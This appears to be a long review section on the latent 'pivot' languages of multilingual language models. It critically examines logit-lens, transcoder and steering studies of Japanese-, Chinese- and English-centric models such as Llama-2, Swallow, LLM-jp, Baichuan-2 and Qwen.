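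Comparing existing models is a weak way to decide between these predictions, because the models differ in more than their data. Llama-2 and LLM-jp 2.0 also differ in vocabulary and total amount of training. Swallow started from Llama-2's parameters, but Fujii and colleagues added Japanese tokens and set each new token's initial vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces Llama-2 had split it into. The added tokens may make Japanese words easier to decode from Swallow's middle layers regardless of the mix. Fujii and colleagues also compared versions with and without the added tokens, and found little difference in performance except in summarisation. Applying the logit lens to both versions would show how much of the Japanese decoded from the middle layers is due to the added vocabulary.

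### Five mixes with the same tokeniser

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided this problem by training their own models. Four of them had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of their training text, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. All five models used the same tokeniser, trained on equal amounts of all five languages so that English would have no advantage in the vocabulary.

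Instead of decoding hidden states into words, they compared the internal features that the models use for each language. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate model that learns to reproduce, from simpler parts, the outputs of the small networks in all the layers. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters the network in layer $\ell$, the transcoder first calculates

$$z_\ell = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right)$$

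where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z_\ell$ is a feature, a number for how strongly some pattern is present, such as a mention of seasons or of French text. The transcoder had 24,576 features for each layer, compared with 768 numbers in the hidden state. It then combines the features into an estimate of the network's output in layer $\ell'$:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \leq \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

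The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell'$, so a feature from layer 3 can contribute directly to the output of layer 3 or any later layer. The transcoder therefore doesn't have to find the same feature again in every layer. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. The result is an approximation, and Harrasse and colleagues stopped training once the transcoders explained more than 70% of the variance in the outputs and few enough features were active.

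They then asked how evenly each feature was active across languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the fraction of a feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$, its multilingual score is the entropy of those fractions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. The sample contained the same number of sequences in each language, so the imbalance in the training text could not directly raise the scores of English features.

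In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The curve was much the same for every proportion of English, including in the model without English, which peaked in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need English, or any dominant language, to develop features that several languages share.

Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the sharing an architectural property. The experiment can't support that claim, because all the models learned from several languages and the smaller ones behaved differently. In a second series, four-layer models trained on simple children's stories showed no rise and fall. Sharing in the middle layers may require a certain depth and perhaps a certain kind of data.

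They also call the shared representation a "pivot language", but it is closer to a concept space. Their score does not measure which words the logit lens would find. A feature for seasons might be active in all five languages and still raise the probability of English "seasons" more than that of French "saisons". The shared features therefore fit the third prediction, but they don't rule out a pivot that changes with the mix. Applying the logit lens to the same five models would be a more direct test, especially in the model without English, whose middle layers may not favour any single language. The researchers have released the models, so others could run this test.

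The mix did affect how well the languages used the shared features. Harrasse and colleagues traced which features contributed to particular answers. One prompt asked for the opposite of "men", and in most languages the answer depended partly on a group of features for men and women. With the Arabic prompt, that group was missing in the model trained on 90% English but present when English was reduced to 50%. When the researchers added the missing group's contribution, the model gave the correct Arabic answer. They had assembled such groups by hand and tried a range of strengths for the added signal, so the example illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

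Another of their results points to a stronger pull from English, but one can't put much weight on it without knowing how they calculated it. They report that features specific to other languages overlapped with English-specific features by 77% when English made up 20% of the training text, and by 84% when it made up 90%. They define a feature as belonging to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each. Overlaps of around 80% are practically impossible under this definition, so the researchers must have calculated them in some other way.

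The last layers were more specific to each language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language became much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment. They also gave a model extra training in Arabic, German or Chinese, and in each case the features changed most in the late layers. Swallow's Japanese stage might likewise have changed how Llama-2 produces Japanese more than how it represents meaning. That would leave English in its middle layers, but the model given extra training in these experiments was far smaller.

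Small models are useful here because researchers can train several of them and change one thing at a time. Even at this size, the models and transcoders took thousands of GPU hours. Each of the 12-layer models was trained on about 3.6 billion tokens, while Llama-2 was trained on about 560 times as many. In the model with 90% English, only about 90 million tokens were Arabic. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may develop mechanisms that these lack. They also did not systematically check whether repeating the training with a different random start would change the results. They found similar features in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta, but could not vary its training mix. Their example prompts for that model also translated from English, so English could not have counted as a pivot.

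### New languages in an English model

*OpenSeal* tests larger models, this time with the logit lens. The researchers started from OLMo 2, which they describe as English-only and which had already trained on four trillion tokens. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter version on another 34.7 billion tokens each. A quarter of each copy's added text came from OLMo 2's original English training data, to prevent forgetting. The rest was ordinary text in nine Southeast Asian languages and Chinese for one copy, and sentences from those ten languages paired with their English translations for the other.

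The paired sentences contained 17.2 billion tokens in the ten languages and 8.8 billion in English. With the original English data included, the second copy's added stage was about half English, compared with a quarter for the first. The new languages made up less than 1% of each copy's total training.

On the Chinese gap-filling task, both copies of the 32-layer model had an English phase around layer 24 through every stage of the added training. Below layer 20, neither language had a meaningful probability, and at layer 20 there was only a weak, unstable preference for English. Learning Chinese mainly changed the layers near the output. Around layer 30, the probability of Chinese rose abruptly early in training in the copy that trained on ordinary text. In the copy that trained with paired sentences, Chinese overtook English more gradually and only late in training.

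This result is expected if the language with the largest share of the training data becomes the pivot, since English led by a wide margin over all the training. English was also the largest single language in the added stage of both copies, because the ten new languages split the rest. The result therefore can't show whether the total or the last stage matters more. Swallow is a better test of that, because different languages dominate its last stage and its total. The *OpenSeal* results do show that a model can train on a stage that is three-quarters non-English and still have English in the middle layers.

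The copy that trained on translations generally had more English in its decoded layers, especially the last two. The researchers suggest that this may reflect stronger transfer between languages, which would also explain its better translations. A simpler explanation is that its added stage contained twice as much English. The researchers also trained a third copy on the same English text, but with unrelated sentences in place of the translations. Its average score for translation out of English fell from 31.1 to 22.0, so the pairing clearly helped. But they report no logit-lens results for this copy, so we can't tell whether the pairing or the amount of English kept English prominent in the late layers.

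### Pivots that help other languages

Foroutan and colleagues also write about English as a pivot, but they use the word differently, for a language with plenty of training text whose presence helps a model learn other languages. They compared English and Russian in this role, using 1.1-billion-parameter models. One group of target languages was Slavic except for Mongolian, and the other was made up of languages written in Cyrillic script, such as Kazakh and Ukrainian. If similarity mattered most, Russian should have helped both groups more than English did.

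English and Russian worked about equally well as pivots when the pivot made up no more than half of the training text. Russian had a slight advantage when the pivot's share reached 60% or more, which left little text in the target languages. A mixture of English and Russian gave the best results. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English helps because English text covers so many subjects, and that a related language becomes more valuable when a model has little else to learn from.

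The result resembles the prediction that similarity determines the pivot, but the experiment measured how well the models predicted text and did not examine their middle layers. Training on Russian text could improve a model's Ukrainian even if no Russian words appear when researchers decode those layers.

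## Japanese-specialised models and their Chinese, French and Arabic counterparts

The idea that similarity determines a model's latent language came from experiments on models built for a language other than English. Zhong and colleagues chose two such models each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic, and compared all eight with Llama-2. Swallow, Chinese-LLaMA-2, Claire-Mistral and SambaLingo-Arabic were made by further pretraining English-dominated models. LLM-jp-3, Baichuan-2, Lucie and Jais were trained from scratch on English and the specialised language together.

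The study appeared in three versions over about a year. A preprint of August 2024 compared Llama-2 and Swallow with LLM-jp 2.0, all with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, March 2025) varied the source and target languages one at a time. The full version, of July 2025, added Chinese, French and Arabic and replaced LLM-jp 2.0 with LLM-jp-3. All three versions use the logit lens and the same 166 word sets. They plot the results as curves over the layers, which show which language leads more reliably than they show the exact size of the lead.

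### Filling gaps in a model's own language

For the gap-filling task, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each word in each language, and the researchers blanked out the word. The Japanese prompt for 音楽 ("music") describes it as the art of sound that people can hear. The researchers recorded the probability of the answer at every layer, both in the specialised language and in English.

Llama-2 used English as a pivot in all four languages. In the models with continued pretraining, words from the specialised language appeared fairly early, but English was stronger in most of these models. In the models trained from scratch, the specialised language was strongest from the early layers onwards, and English played little part. Zhong and colleagues had already found in their preprint that English almost disappeared from the middle layers of LLM-jp 2.0 when the model filled gaps in Japanese sentences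 or copied Japanese words.

When the task was in Japanese, only English could count as a pivot, and LLM-jp-3 showed hardly any English. The result for Jais is more surprising, because most of its training data was English, yet its middle layers yielded mainly Arabic when it processed Arabic sentences. The language with the largest share of the training data is therefore not the pivot in every task.

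Swallow is harder to classify. English is stronger than Japanese in its middle layers, which fits its training as a whole. But Japanese made up only about 4% of all the training tokens, so it was not obvious that it would appear in those layers at all. It may have appeared because the Japanese training came late or because of the added vocabulary.

Lucie was the exception among the models trained from scratch, because English was sometimes more probable than French. Zhong and colleagues could have removed shared words from the list and rerun the test to check whether they were the cause. GPT-4 supplied the Arabic words, and the researchers could not verify the translations or tell whether Arabic speakers commonly use them. The researchers suspect this lowered the probability of Arabic in both Arabic models.

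### Translating between two other languages

Zhong and colleagues also tested LLM-jp 2.0 on tasks in French and Chinese. The middle layers gave Japanese words a much higher probability than English ones when the answer had to be in Chinese, but favoured English when it had to be in French. This pattern held for translation, copying and gap-filling. LLM-jp 2.0 was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, so their shares of the training data can't explain why the favoured language changed with the language of the answer.

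In Llama-2, the probability of Japanese was close to zero in all of these tasks. In Swallow's middle layers, both English and Japanese appeared in every task, and English had the higher probability.

Swallow also produced the one exception to the pattern. Japanese was more probable in translation from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese. The preprint suggests that Swallow's training data may have contained lists of French and Chinese word pairs, but notes that this would be difficult to verify.

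The later experiments suggest a different explanation, because the source language also affected the results. Zhong and colleagues first kept English as the source and changed the target from English to French, Chinese and then Japanese. They then kept Japanese as the target and moved the source through the same four languages. In both series, as the changing language came closer to Japanese, Japanese became more probable in the middle layers and English less so. A Chinese source should therefore make Japanese more probable in Swallow's middle layers, even when the answer is in French. However, this would explain the exception only if the source had more influence than the target, and in these experiments their influence was similar.

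Many runs in those two series also do not meet the strict definition of a pivot, because English was the source language or Japanese was the target language.

#### The probabilistic cascade

The full study covered all 16 combinations of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target, including the four same-language pairs, in which the model only has to copy. A source language close to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in the earlier middle layers, while a target language close to Japanese raised it in the later ones.

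Zhong and colleagues describe a "probabilistic cascade" in models trained from scratch. A latent language close to the source peaks first and declines, then one close to the target does the same, and the target language comes last. They also report the cascade in Baichuan-2, whose two latent languages are English and Chinese, so a translation from French into Japanese should pass through English and then Chinese. In Swallow and Chinese-LLaMA-2, English and the added language were instead mixed together in the same layers.

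The cascade appears in averages over many words, and individual words need not follow it. When translating "préparation" into Chinese, LLM-jp-3 produced 準備, which the researchers present as an example of a single latent language, whereas Swallow produced both 準備 and "prepar". Suppose half the words passed only through English, peaking at layer 22, and the other half only through Japanese, peaking at layer 30. The average would show one peak after the other even though no word had passed through both languages. Counting the prompts on which English leads at one layer and Japanese at a later one would show how often individual words follow the cascade.

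#### Similar languages or similar spelling

A more general problem with the explanation by similarity is that the two pairs of languages the study treats as similar, English and French and Chinese and Japanese, also have words that look alike. A model about to write 原则, the Chinese word for "principle", has to raise the probability of 原, which also counts towards the Japanese 原則. LLM-jp has seen little Chinese, so after 原 it may well favour the Japanese 則. The Japanese score would then rise even if the model had not used Japanese as a pivot. French "principe" and English "principle" overlap in the same way.

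Shared characters can't fully explain why LLM-jp leans towards Japanese when writing Chinese, because 準備 and 准备 have none in common. Rerunning the experiment on only such pairs would show how much of the effect remains. Korean would be another useful target because its grammar resembles that of Japanese but its script is different, so shared spelling could not explain a lean towards Japanese.

The French models fit the pattern least well. Claire-Mistral had a low probability of French in its middle layers in every combination, even when French was the source or target. Similarity alone would predict a good deal of French in those cases. Presumably a language also appears only after enough training in it, and Claire's French stage may have been too small. Claire also started from Mistral rather than Llama-2. Lucie had a higher probability of French, roughly in balance with English.

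All these results depend on decoding. Bayazit and colleagues followed two other models through pretraining and found that decoding disagreed with the positions of hidden states throughout.

### Turning an English state into a Japanese one

If the middle layers of Swallow yield an English word and the last layer yields its Japanese translation, something in between must change the language while keeping the meaning. Zhong and colleagues tried to isolate that change. They picked 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms in which each word is a single token in Swallow's vocabulary, and put them into the translation prompts. English usually peaked around layer 25, so they subtracted the hidden state at layer 26 from the one at layer 40 and averaged the differences:

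$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\left(h_i^{(40)} - h_i^{(26)}\right)$$

They then added this average shift to a hidden state from layer 26. The most probable token was usually the English word before the addition, and the top tokens were Japanese afterwards. They added the same vector for every word, so it can't have supplied the meaning, which must already have been in the hidden state at layer 26.

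The shift was also concentrated in a few of the hidden state's 5,120 dimensions, while most barely changed. The researchers concluded that the few that changed a great deal identify the language and that the others carry meaning shared between languages.

That conclusion needs a control that the preprint lacks. The average contains everything the last 14 layers do to a hidden state, and part of that may be the same for any output language. Repeating the subtraction with English as the target and comparing the two shifts would have revealed the common part. The preprint also gives examples of the effect but no success rate.

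The same group made such a comparison in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025), but on Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 instead of the Japanese models. The paper selects dimensions in two ways, each using only 50 sentences. The first method compares the dimensions' values at about layer 20 with those at the last layer, in a single language. The second compares their values at the last layer for English sentences and their translations into the target language, which rules out differences due to depth. Both methods keep the 400 dimensions that differ most. The researchers then overwrite these dimensions with scaled averages for the target language while the model processes an English sentence.

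In the comparison between layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 dimensions, and French and Japanese shared 88. Two random sets of 400 from the model's 4,096 dimensions would share about 39, so even French and Japanese overlap more than twice as much as expected by chance. Some of these dimensions probably change with depth in any language. The lists from the two methods share only 44.6% of their dimensions, but 77.6% when each list is cut to the top 50. The number of dimensions that are really related to language may therefore be much smaller than 400.

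Overwriting the dimensions changed the output language. The prompt asked for a translation without naming the language, so the intervention had to supply it. 鐘, 程 and colleagues (2026) report in *疎な言語固有の次元の同定およびそれを用いた大規模言語モデルの多言語生成制御* (a Japanese version of the paper) that, with the single-language method, the smaller Llama-2 wrote in the intended language 91.1% of the time overall and 76.5% of the time for Japanese. The rates for Aya-23, which has a more multilingual training mix, were only 55.6% overall and 22.8% for Chinese. Interventions before about layer 13 had almost no effect on Llama-2, perhaps because later layers overwrote them.

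### Newer Japanese models

Researchers have since applied the logit lens to several newer Japanese models. One study uses the fact that a Japanese word can be written in several scripts. "Study", for example, is 学習 in kanji, がくしゅう in hiragana and ガクシュウ in katakana. In *日本語 LLMは内部でどの表記を経由するか* ("Which script do Japanese LLMs pass through internally?"), 石田, 辻村 and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert katakana into hiragana. Kanji appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if it appeared in the intermediate layers, it would be something like a pivot within a single language.

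In LLM-jp-3-13B, the kanji 学習 and 学 appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote the word in hiragana. The probability of kanji rose between about layers 25 and 35. To compare models, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens containing kanji at each layer, then averaged the totals over the layers. They did this for 182 words that can be written in kanji and 190 loanwords, such as "computer", that normally aren't written in kanji. The last column below shows the difference between the scores for the two sets of words.

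| Model | Main training | Words with kanji | Loanwords | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3-13B | English and Japanese from scratch | 0.405 | 0.296 | 0.109 |
| Sarashina2-7B | Mainly Japanese | 0.274 | 0.265 | 0.009 |
| Yi-6B | Mainly Chinese | 0.069 | 0.095 | −0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B | Llama-3.1 with added Japanese | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly English | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

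The two models trained heavily on Japanese from the start have by far the highest scores. But a word's kanji spelling can't account for most of the score, because loanwords score almost as high. Only LLM-jp-3 has a sizeable difference between loanwords and words written in kanji. In Sarashina2, kanji tokens are common in the middle layers regardless of the word.

The newer Swallow is in some ways a more extreme case than the one from the Kyoto study. Latin-alphabet tokens dominated its layers almost to the end, when hiragana abruptly became dominant. 石田 and colleagues conclude that adding Japanese text to a finished model does not automatically produce the kanji stage, and that the original pretraining and the tokeniser may also matter. The two Swallow results aren't directly comparable, because their base models differ and a token in Latin letters need not be an English word, let alone the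 right one. Converting katakana into hiragana also doesn't require knowing what the word means. The paper appeared without peer review.

*大規模言語モデルにおける方言生成過程の内部機序分析* (平川, 坂井 and colleagues, 2026) tracked word endings typical of the Kansai and Tohoku dialects through the layers of smaller versions of LLM-jp-3, Sarashina2.2 and Swallow. The endings first appeared in middle layers, such as layer 19 or 23. Conversations in standard Japanese showed a similar rise, so the timing isn't peculiar to dialect. The study did not measure whether the standard form of an ending appeared before the dialect form, as it would if the models pivoted through standard Japanese.

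#### Filler text in other languages

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether a model performs better when it keeps to one latent language. The study tried to disturb the latent language by placing long passages in Japanese, English or Chinese before each question. In one of the models, the 1.8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3, the latent language changed easily. For Chinese questions about geography and culture, its steadiest latent language was Japanese when the passages were in Chinese and filled up to 60% of the maximum input, and English when the Chinese passages were longer. When the passages were in English, it was English in four of five cases.

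The lean towards Japanese on Chinese questions resembles the Kyoto result, but the language labels are unreliable. 尾崎, 平岡 and colleagues (2026) explain in *大規模言語モデルの潜在言語は一貫しているべきか？*, a Japanese version of the study, that they left out translation between Japanese and Chinese because they could not identify the language of individual tokens. The same ambiguity affects Japanese labels on Chinese questions.

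Researchers found no reliable link between a steady latent language and correct answers. This is only weak evidence that steadiness doesn't matter, because each correlation rests on five data points, and LLM-jp-3 got only 2% to 7% of the Chinese culture questions right, which leaves little room for accuracy to vary.

#### Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking

Jinnai (2026) compared three models, each built on the one before. The first was Qwen-3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second, Qwen3-Swallow-8B, had continued pretraining in Japanese and then further training in following instructions and reasoning in English. The third, Jinnai's own CAT-Thinking, writes out its reasoning in Japanese before it answers. Jinnai trained it with supervised learning on reasoning that another model had translated into Japanese, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded Japanese reasoning and correct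 answers.

The continued pretraining seems to have been necessary. When Jinnai applied the same first stages directly to Qwen-3, only 6 of 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps. The Swallow version reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

Jinnai applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning and measured the preference for non-English tokens at each layer to see where the language changed. Qwen-3 switched to English at an earlier layer than CAT-Thinking and Swallow. Those two had similar curves until near the final layer, where only Swallow switched to English. The table gives CAT-Thinking's preference minus Swallow's.

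| Test | Layers at 40–70% of depth | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions in English | −0.098 | +0.435 |
| GPQA in Japanese | −0.053 | +0.569 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | +0.021 | +0.341 |
| HumanEval, programming | +0.033 | +0.553 |

Differences in the middle layers are small and go in both directions, while those near the output are large in every test. The reinforcement learning and the supervised training before it therefore appear to have changed mainly the language in which the model writes. Jinnai interprets the curves differently, as a sign that Japanese reasoning is not just a surface effect.

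Using the first reasoning token narrows the measurement further. CAT-Thinking learned to open its reasoning with a stock phrase about whether it is allowed to solve the problem, which appeared in 99.6% of GPQA cases and all AIME cases. The first token in those cases therefore usually has little to do with the problem. The phrase appeared in only 31% of HumanEval cases, but the gap in the last layers was just as large, so the late change is not an artefact of the phrase. A later position in the reasoning would still be a better place to look for a latent language.

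Jinnai could not separate Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, which matters more here than it would for Llama-based models because Qwen-3 handles Chinese well. On a science question Jinnai inspected by hand, CAT-Thinking's layers yielded mostly Japanese from early on, while those of Qwen-3 and Swallow yielded many Chinese tokens. Some of Swallow's preference for non-English tokens may therefore be Chinese inherited from Qwen-3 rather than a result of its Japanese training.

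### Questions about "our country"

A latent language would matter more if it influenced a model's answers as well as its intermediate processing. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the name of its highest mountain. They first asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded its answers as references. Then they replaced the country's name with "our country", asked again, and tracked the probabilities of both references through the layers. The Chinese, French and Arabic versions used China, France and Saudi Arabia instead of Japan.

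When the question was in Japanese, most of Llama-2's middle layers favoured the American answer, and the Japanese answer caught up only near the end, if at all. For example, Llama-2 answered 英語 ("English") when asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered 日本語 ("Japanese"), and their layers favoured the Japanese answer much earlier. When the question was in English, all three models leaned towards the American answer. The other languages gave similar results.

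The researchers conclude that a latent language brings its culture with it. But their two reference answers, an American one in English and a Japanese one in Japanese, differ in both language and culture. If a middle layer produced "Mount Fuji" in English, it would match neither. Separating the two effects would take four references, with the American and Japanese answers each given in both languages. The Japanese wording may also have caused some confusion because it used 本国, which usually means a person's home country as seen from abroad, instead of 我が国, the normal expression for "our country".

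An example from the earlier versions of the study suggests that a model's intermediate layers can favour an answer that fits Japanese culture while the decoded words are still English. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the month in which the school year starts in Japan, which is April. The most probable token was "September", the usual American answer, from layers 26 to 30, and "April" at layers 32 and 34. The wrong month briefly returned as "nine" at layer 36, followed by 四, the "four" of the Japanese word for April.

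Swallow produced "September" at layer 26 and 九 ("nine") at layer 36. The paper mentions only 九, which makes Swallow's predictions seem slightly less influenced by the American school calendar than they were. LLM-jp 2.0 never produced "September" but did produce 八 ("eight") at layers 22 and 24. The paper attributes this to disorder in the early layers, but it could also reflect the American calendar, since many American schools start in August.

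A simpler explanation for the Japanese models' better answers is that they know more about Japan. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that scores on tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text. The trend was much the same for models with continued pretraining and models trained from scratch. The same Japanese text could have given Swallow both its knowledge of Japan and the Japanese words in its middle layers, without either causing the other.

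The scores Jinnai reports fit this explanation. On a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, Qwen-3 scored 70.8% and Swallow, which was trained on extra Japanese text, scored 88.3%. CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, scored 86.7% on that test, but on a test of cultural bias it scored 85.8% against Swallow's 97.9%. Its additional training was mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, which may have weakened its social judgement. The language of a model's written reasoning is also distinct from its latent language. A direct test would change only the latent language and not the training text, for instance by steering Llama-2's middle layers towards Japanese and asking the 49 questions again.

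## Chinese-centric models: Baichuan-2 and Qwen

If the pivot language follows the training data, a model trained mostly on Chinese should process English text the way Llama-2 processes Chinese text. Baichuan-2, which the Chinese company Baichuan released in 2023, comes close to this, as its intermediate layers lean towards Chinese when it processes English. The evidence for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is more mixed and points partly towards English as the pivot.

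### The same sentences in Llama, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM

Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences through four models with seven or eight billion parameters. English dominated the training data of Llama-2 and Llama-3, Chinese dominated that of Baichuan-2, and BLOOM was trained on a fairly even mix of languages. At each layer, they scored every language by how strongly the decoded tokens pointed to it.

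| Model | Text | Intermediate layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Chinese | English | Chinese |
| Baichuan-2 | English | Chinese | English |
| BLOOM | English or Chinese | No clear language | Language of the text |

One would expect this pattern if the training mix determines the pivot. When Wu and colleagues looked at the tokens closest to the hidden states in BLOOM's intermediate layers, they found mostly symbols with no clear meaning, and the layers did not alternate between recognisable languages.

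A model without a readable pivot might still represent the same meaning in the same way across languages. To check, Wu and colleagues took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the hidden states at the last token. If $x_i$ is an English sentence and $y_i$ its translation, the measure at layer $j$ is

$$D_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\cos\left(h^{(j)}(x_i), h^{(j)}(y_i)\right) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq k}\,\cos\left(h^{(j)}(x_i), h^{(j)}(y_k)\right)$$

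The second term is the average similarity between sentences that don't match. Subtracting it is necessary because hidden states in the same layer can point in similar directions regardless of the text. Translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true of BLOOM. A shared representation therefore doesn't seem to require a dominant language, which agrees with what Harrasse and colleagues found in much smaller models. The dominant language may affect only which words the shared states are close to.

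BLOOM is an imperfect control, however, because it is an older model trained on less text. In another test, Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for a sentence with those for a formal description of who did what to whom. Once they controlled for shared words, BLOOM did little better than chance. Its middle layers may be unreadable as much because it is a weaker model as because its training mix is balanced.

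The evidence for Llama is also stronger than that for Baichuan-2. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Neither token was readable in the early layers, but from layer 17 to layer 31 the English one was much more probable. The Baichuan-2 result comes from the score for whole languages, which counts any Chinese token, including one unrelated to the text. Giving Baichuan-2 English passages and looking for the correct Chinese token would be a stricter test.

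Wu and colleagues also tested whether the Llama models use the English-like content. They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer, scaled it, and added it at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. Across 1,000 texts in each language, the English words changed the sentiment of Llama-3's continuations about as well as the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. The Chinese continuations stayed on topic, with relevance scores of 0.864 and 0.869 in the two directions, compared with 0.869 without steering.

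The researchers had similar success with sums. A model given "4=1+" should continue with 3. When they used English number words to push it towards 2, it usually wrote "2+1", which keeps the equation correct. At the best steering strength, this worked for more than 90% of 846 sums.

These interventions show that later layers respond to content derived from English, but not that the models depend on English. Chinese words steered Chinese text just as well, and a shared concept space would produce the same result. The equivalent experiment on Baichuan-2 would use the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" to steer English text. If Chinese were its pivot in a strong sense, they should work better than the English words.

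### How Chinese is Baichuan-2?

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B because they have the same architecture, size and number of layers, which makes them a good pair. It puts Chinese at about 55% of Baichuan-2's training text, but also repeats the analysis with 40% and 70%, which suggests that the figure is an estimate. Wang, Jo and Mimno (2026) reviewed the documentation of several Chinese models in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* and listed the languages of Baichuan-2's training data as "Unclear".

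The disagreement over whether Baichuan-2 is Chinese-dominant or balanced is therefore understandable. If 70% of its training data were Chinese, the largest language would clearly have become the pivot, but if only 40% were, English might have been the larger language, and Chinese would have become the pivot without being dominant.

The contrast with Llama-2 doesn't depend on the exact share of Chinese in Baichuan-2's training data. Baichuan-2 was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, so even 40% would be about a trillion tokens of Chinese, some 400 times the estimate for Llama-2. This difference accompanies a switch in the intermediate language from English to Chinese.

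The result fits poorly with the idea that similarity to the source and target languages determines the latent language. Zhong and colleagues found both English and Chinese among Baichuan-2's latent languages when it translated. If similarity determined which one the model used, the latent language for English text should be English, but Wu and colleagues found Chinese. Either Chinese has an advantage in this model that similarity doesn't explain, or the two studies' scoring methods differ enough to produce the conflict.

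There is a reason to suspect the scoring. Baichuan-2 has a vocabulary of 125,696 tokens, about four times as large as Llama-2's, and presumably many more of them are Chinese. Suppose the logit lens finds nothing in a layer and gives every token the same probability. The score of language $z$ is then just the average of $p(z \mid w)$ over the vocabulary:

$$p(z \mid h^{(j)}) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} p(z \mid w)$$

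If, hypothetically, Chinese made up 5% of one model's vocabulary and 40% of another's, the models would score 5% and 40% Chinese even at a layer that contained no readable information. The uniform prior that Wu and colleagues used doesn't remove this effect, because it treats languages equally but doesn't equalize vocabularies.

The problem is greatest in the earlier layers, where predictions are often spread over many tokens, as they were in Llama-2. It matters much less where a few tokens have most of the probability. Subtracting each vocabulary's baseline would show how much of Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese remains.

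### What the Qwen reports disclose

The published descriptions of Qwen's training data don't support classing it as another Chinese-dominated model, even though its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. In *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?*, Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues (2024) found that Qwen's report mentioned multilingual data but named no languages other than English and Mandarin. The later review by Wang and colleagues found little more detail for other Chinese models. The table adds the figures for Qwen3 from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

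| Model | Training tokens | Languages disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-2 | 2.6 trillion | Unclear |
| Yi-1.5 | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese |
| InternLM3 | 4 trillion | Mostly Chinese and English web pages, according to an earlier version's report |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion | English, Chinese and others |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | A "significant portion" in English and Chinese, according to an earlier version's report |
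| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects |

These descriptions don't show whether the training data contained more English or Chinese. Qwen3's increase from 29 supported languages to 119 doesn't show this either, since many languages can together make up a small part of the text. Its training data also included code, science, mathematics and synthetic text, and the language of that material could easily affect the balance.

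A model's performance across languages is only indirect evidence of its pivot language. Wang and colleagues compared six models from Chinese developers with four from Western ones on up to 21 languages and language variants. Their measures included reading comprehension and how well a model predicts a text compared with its English version. The two groups' results across languages correlated at 0.93, and the only clear difference was that the Chinese models were better at Mandarin.

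The high correlation mostly means that both groups do poorly in the same languages. Nearly any two models will do better in French than in Burmese, even if one was trained mainly on English and the other mainly on Chinese. One of the six Chinese models was DeepSeek's further-trained version of Llama, so Meta had chosen its pretraining data. The comparison gives no reason to regard Qwen as a typical Chinese-dominated model, but it can't show the share of each language in Qwen's training data.

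### The evidence from inside Qwen

An early lens result sets Qwen apart from Llama-2. Using the logit lens, *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no latent English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5, which the paper describes as "not English-centric". This does not establish that Qwen1.5 pivots through Chinese, however. The experiments used the same language for the prompt and the answer, so a model that worked in the language of the prompt would also show no English.

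Newer versions of Qwen seem to behave differently. Jinnai found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the Japanese-trained models built on it. Other recent studies examine Qwen's reasoning, mostly in mathematics, and rely less on decoded words.

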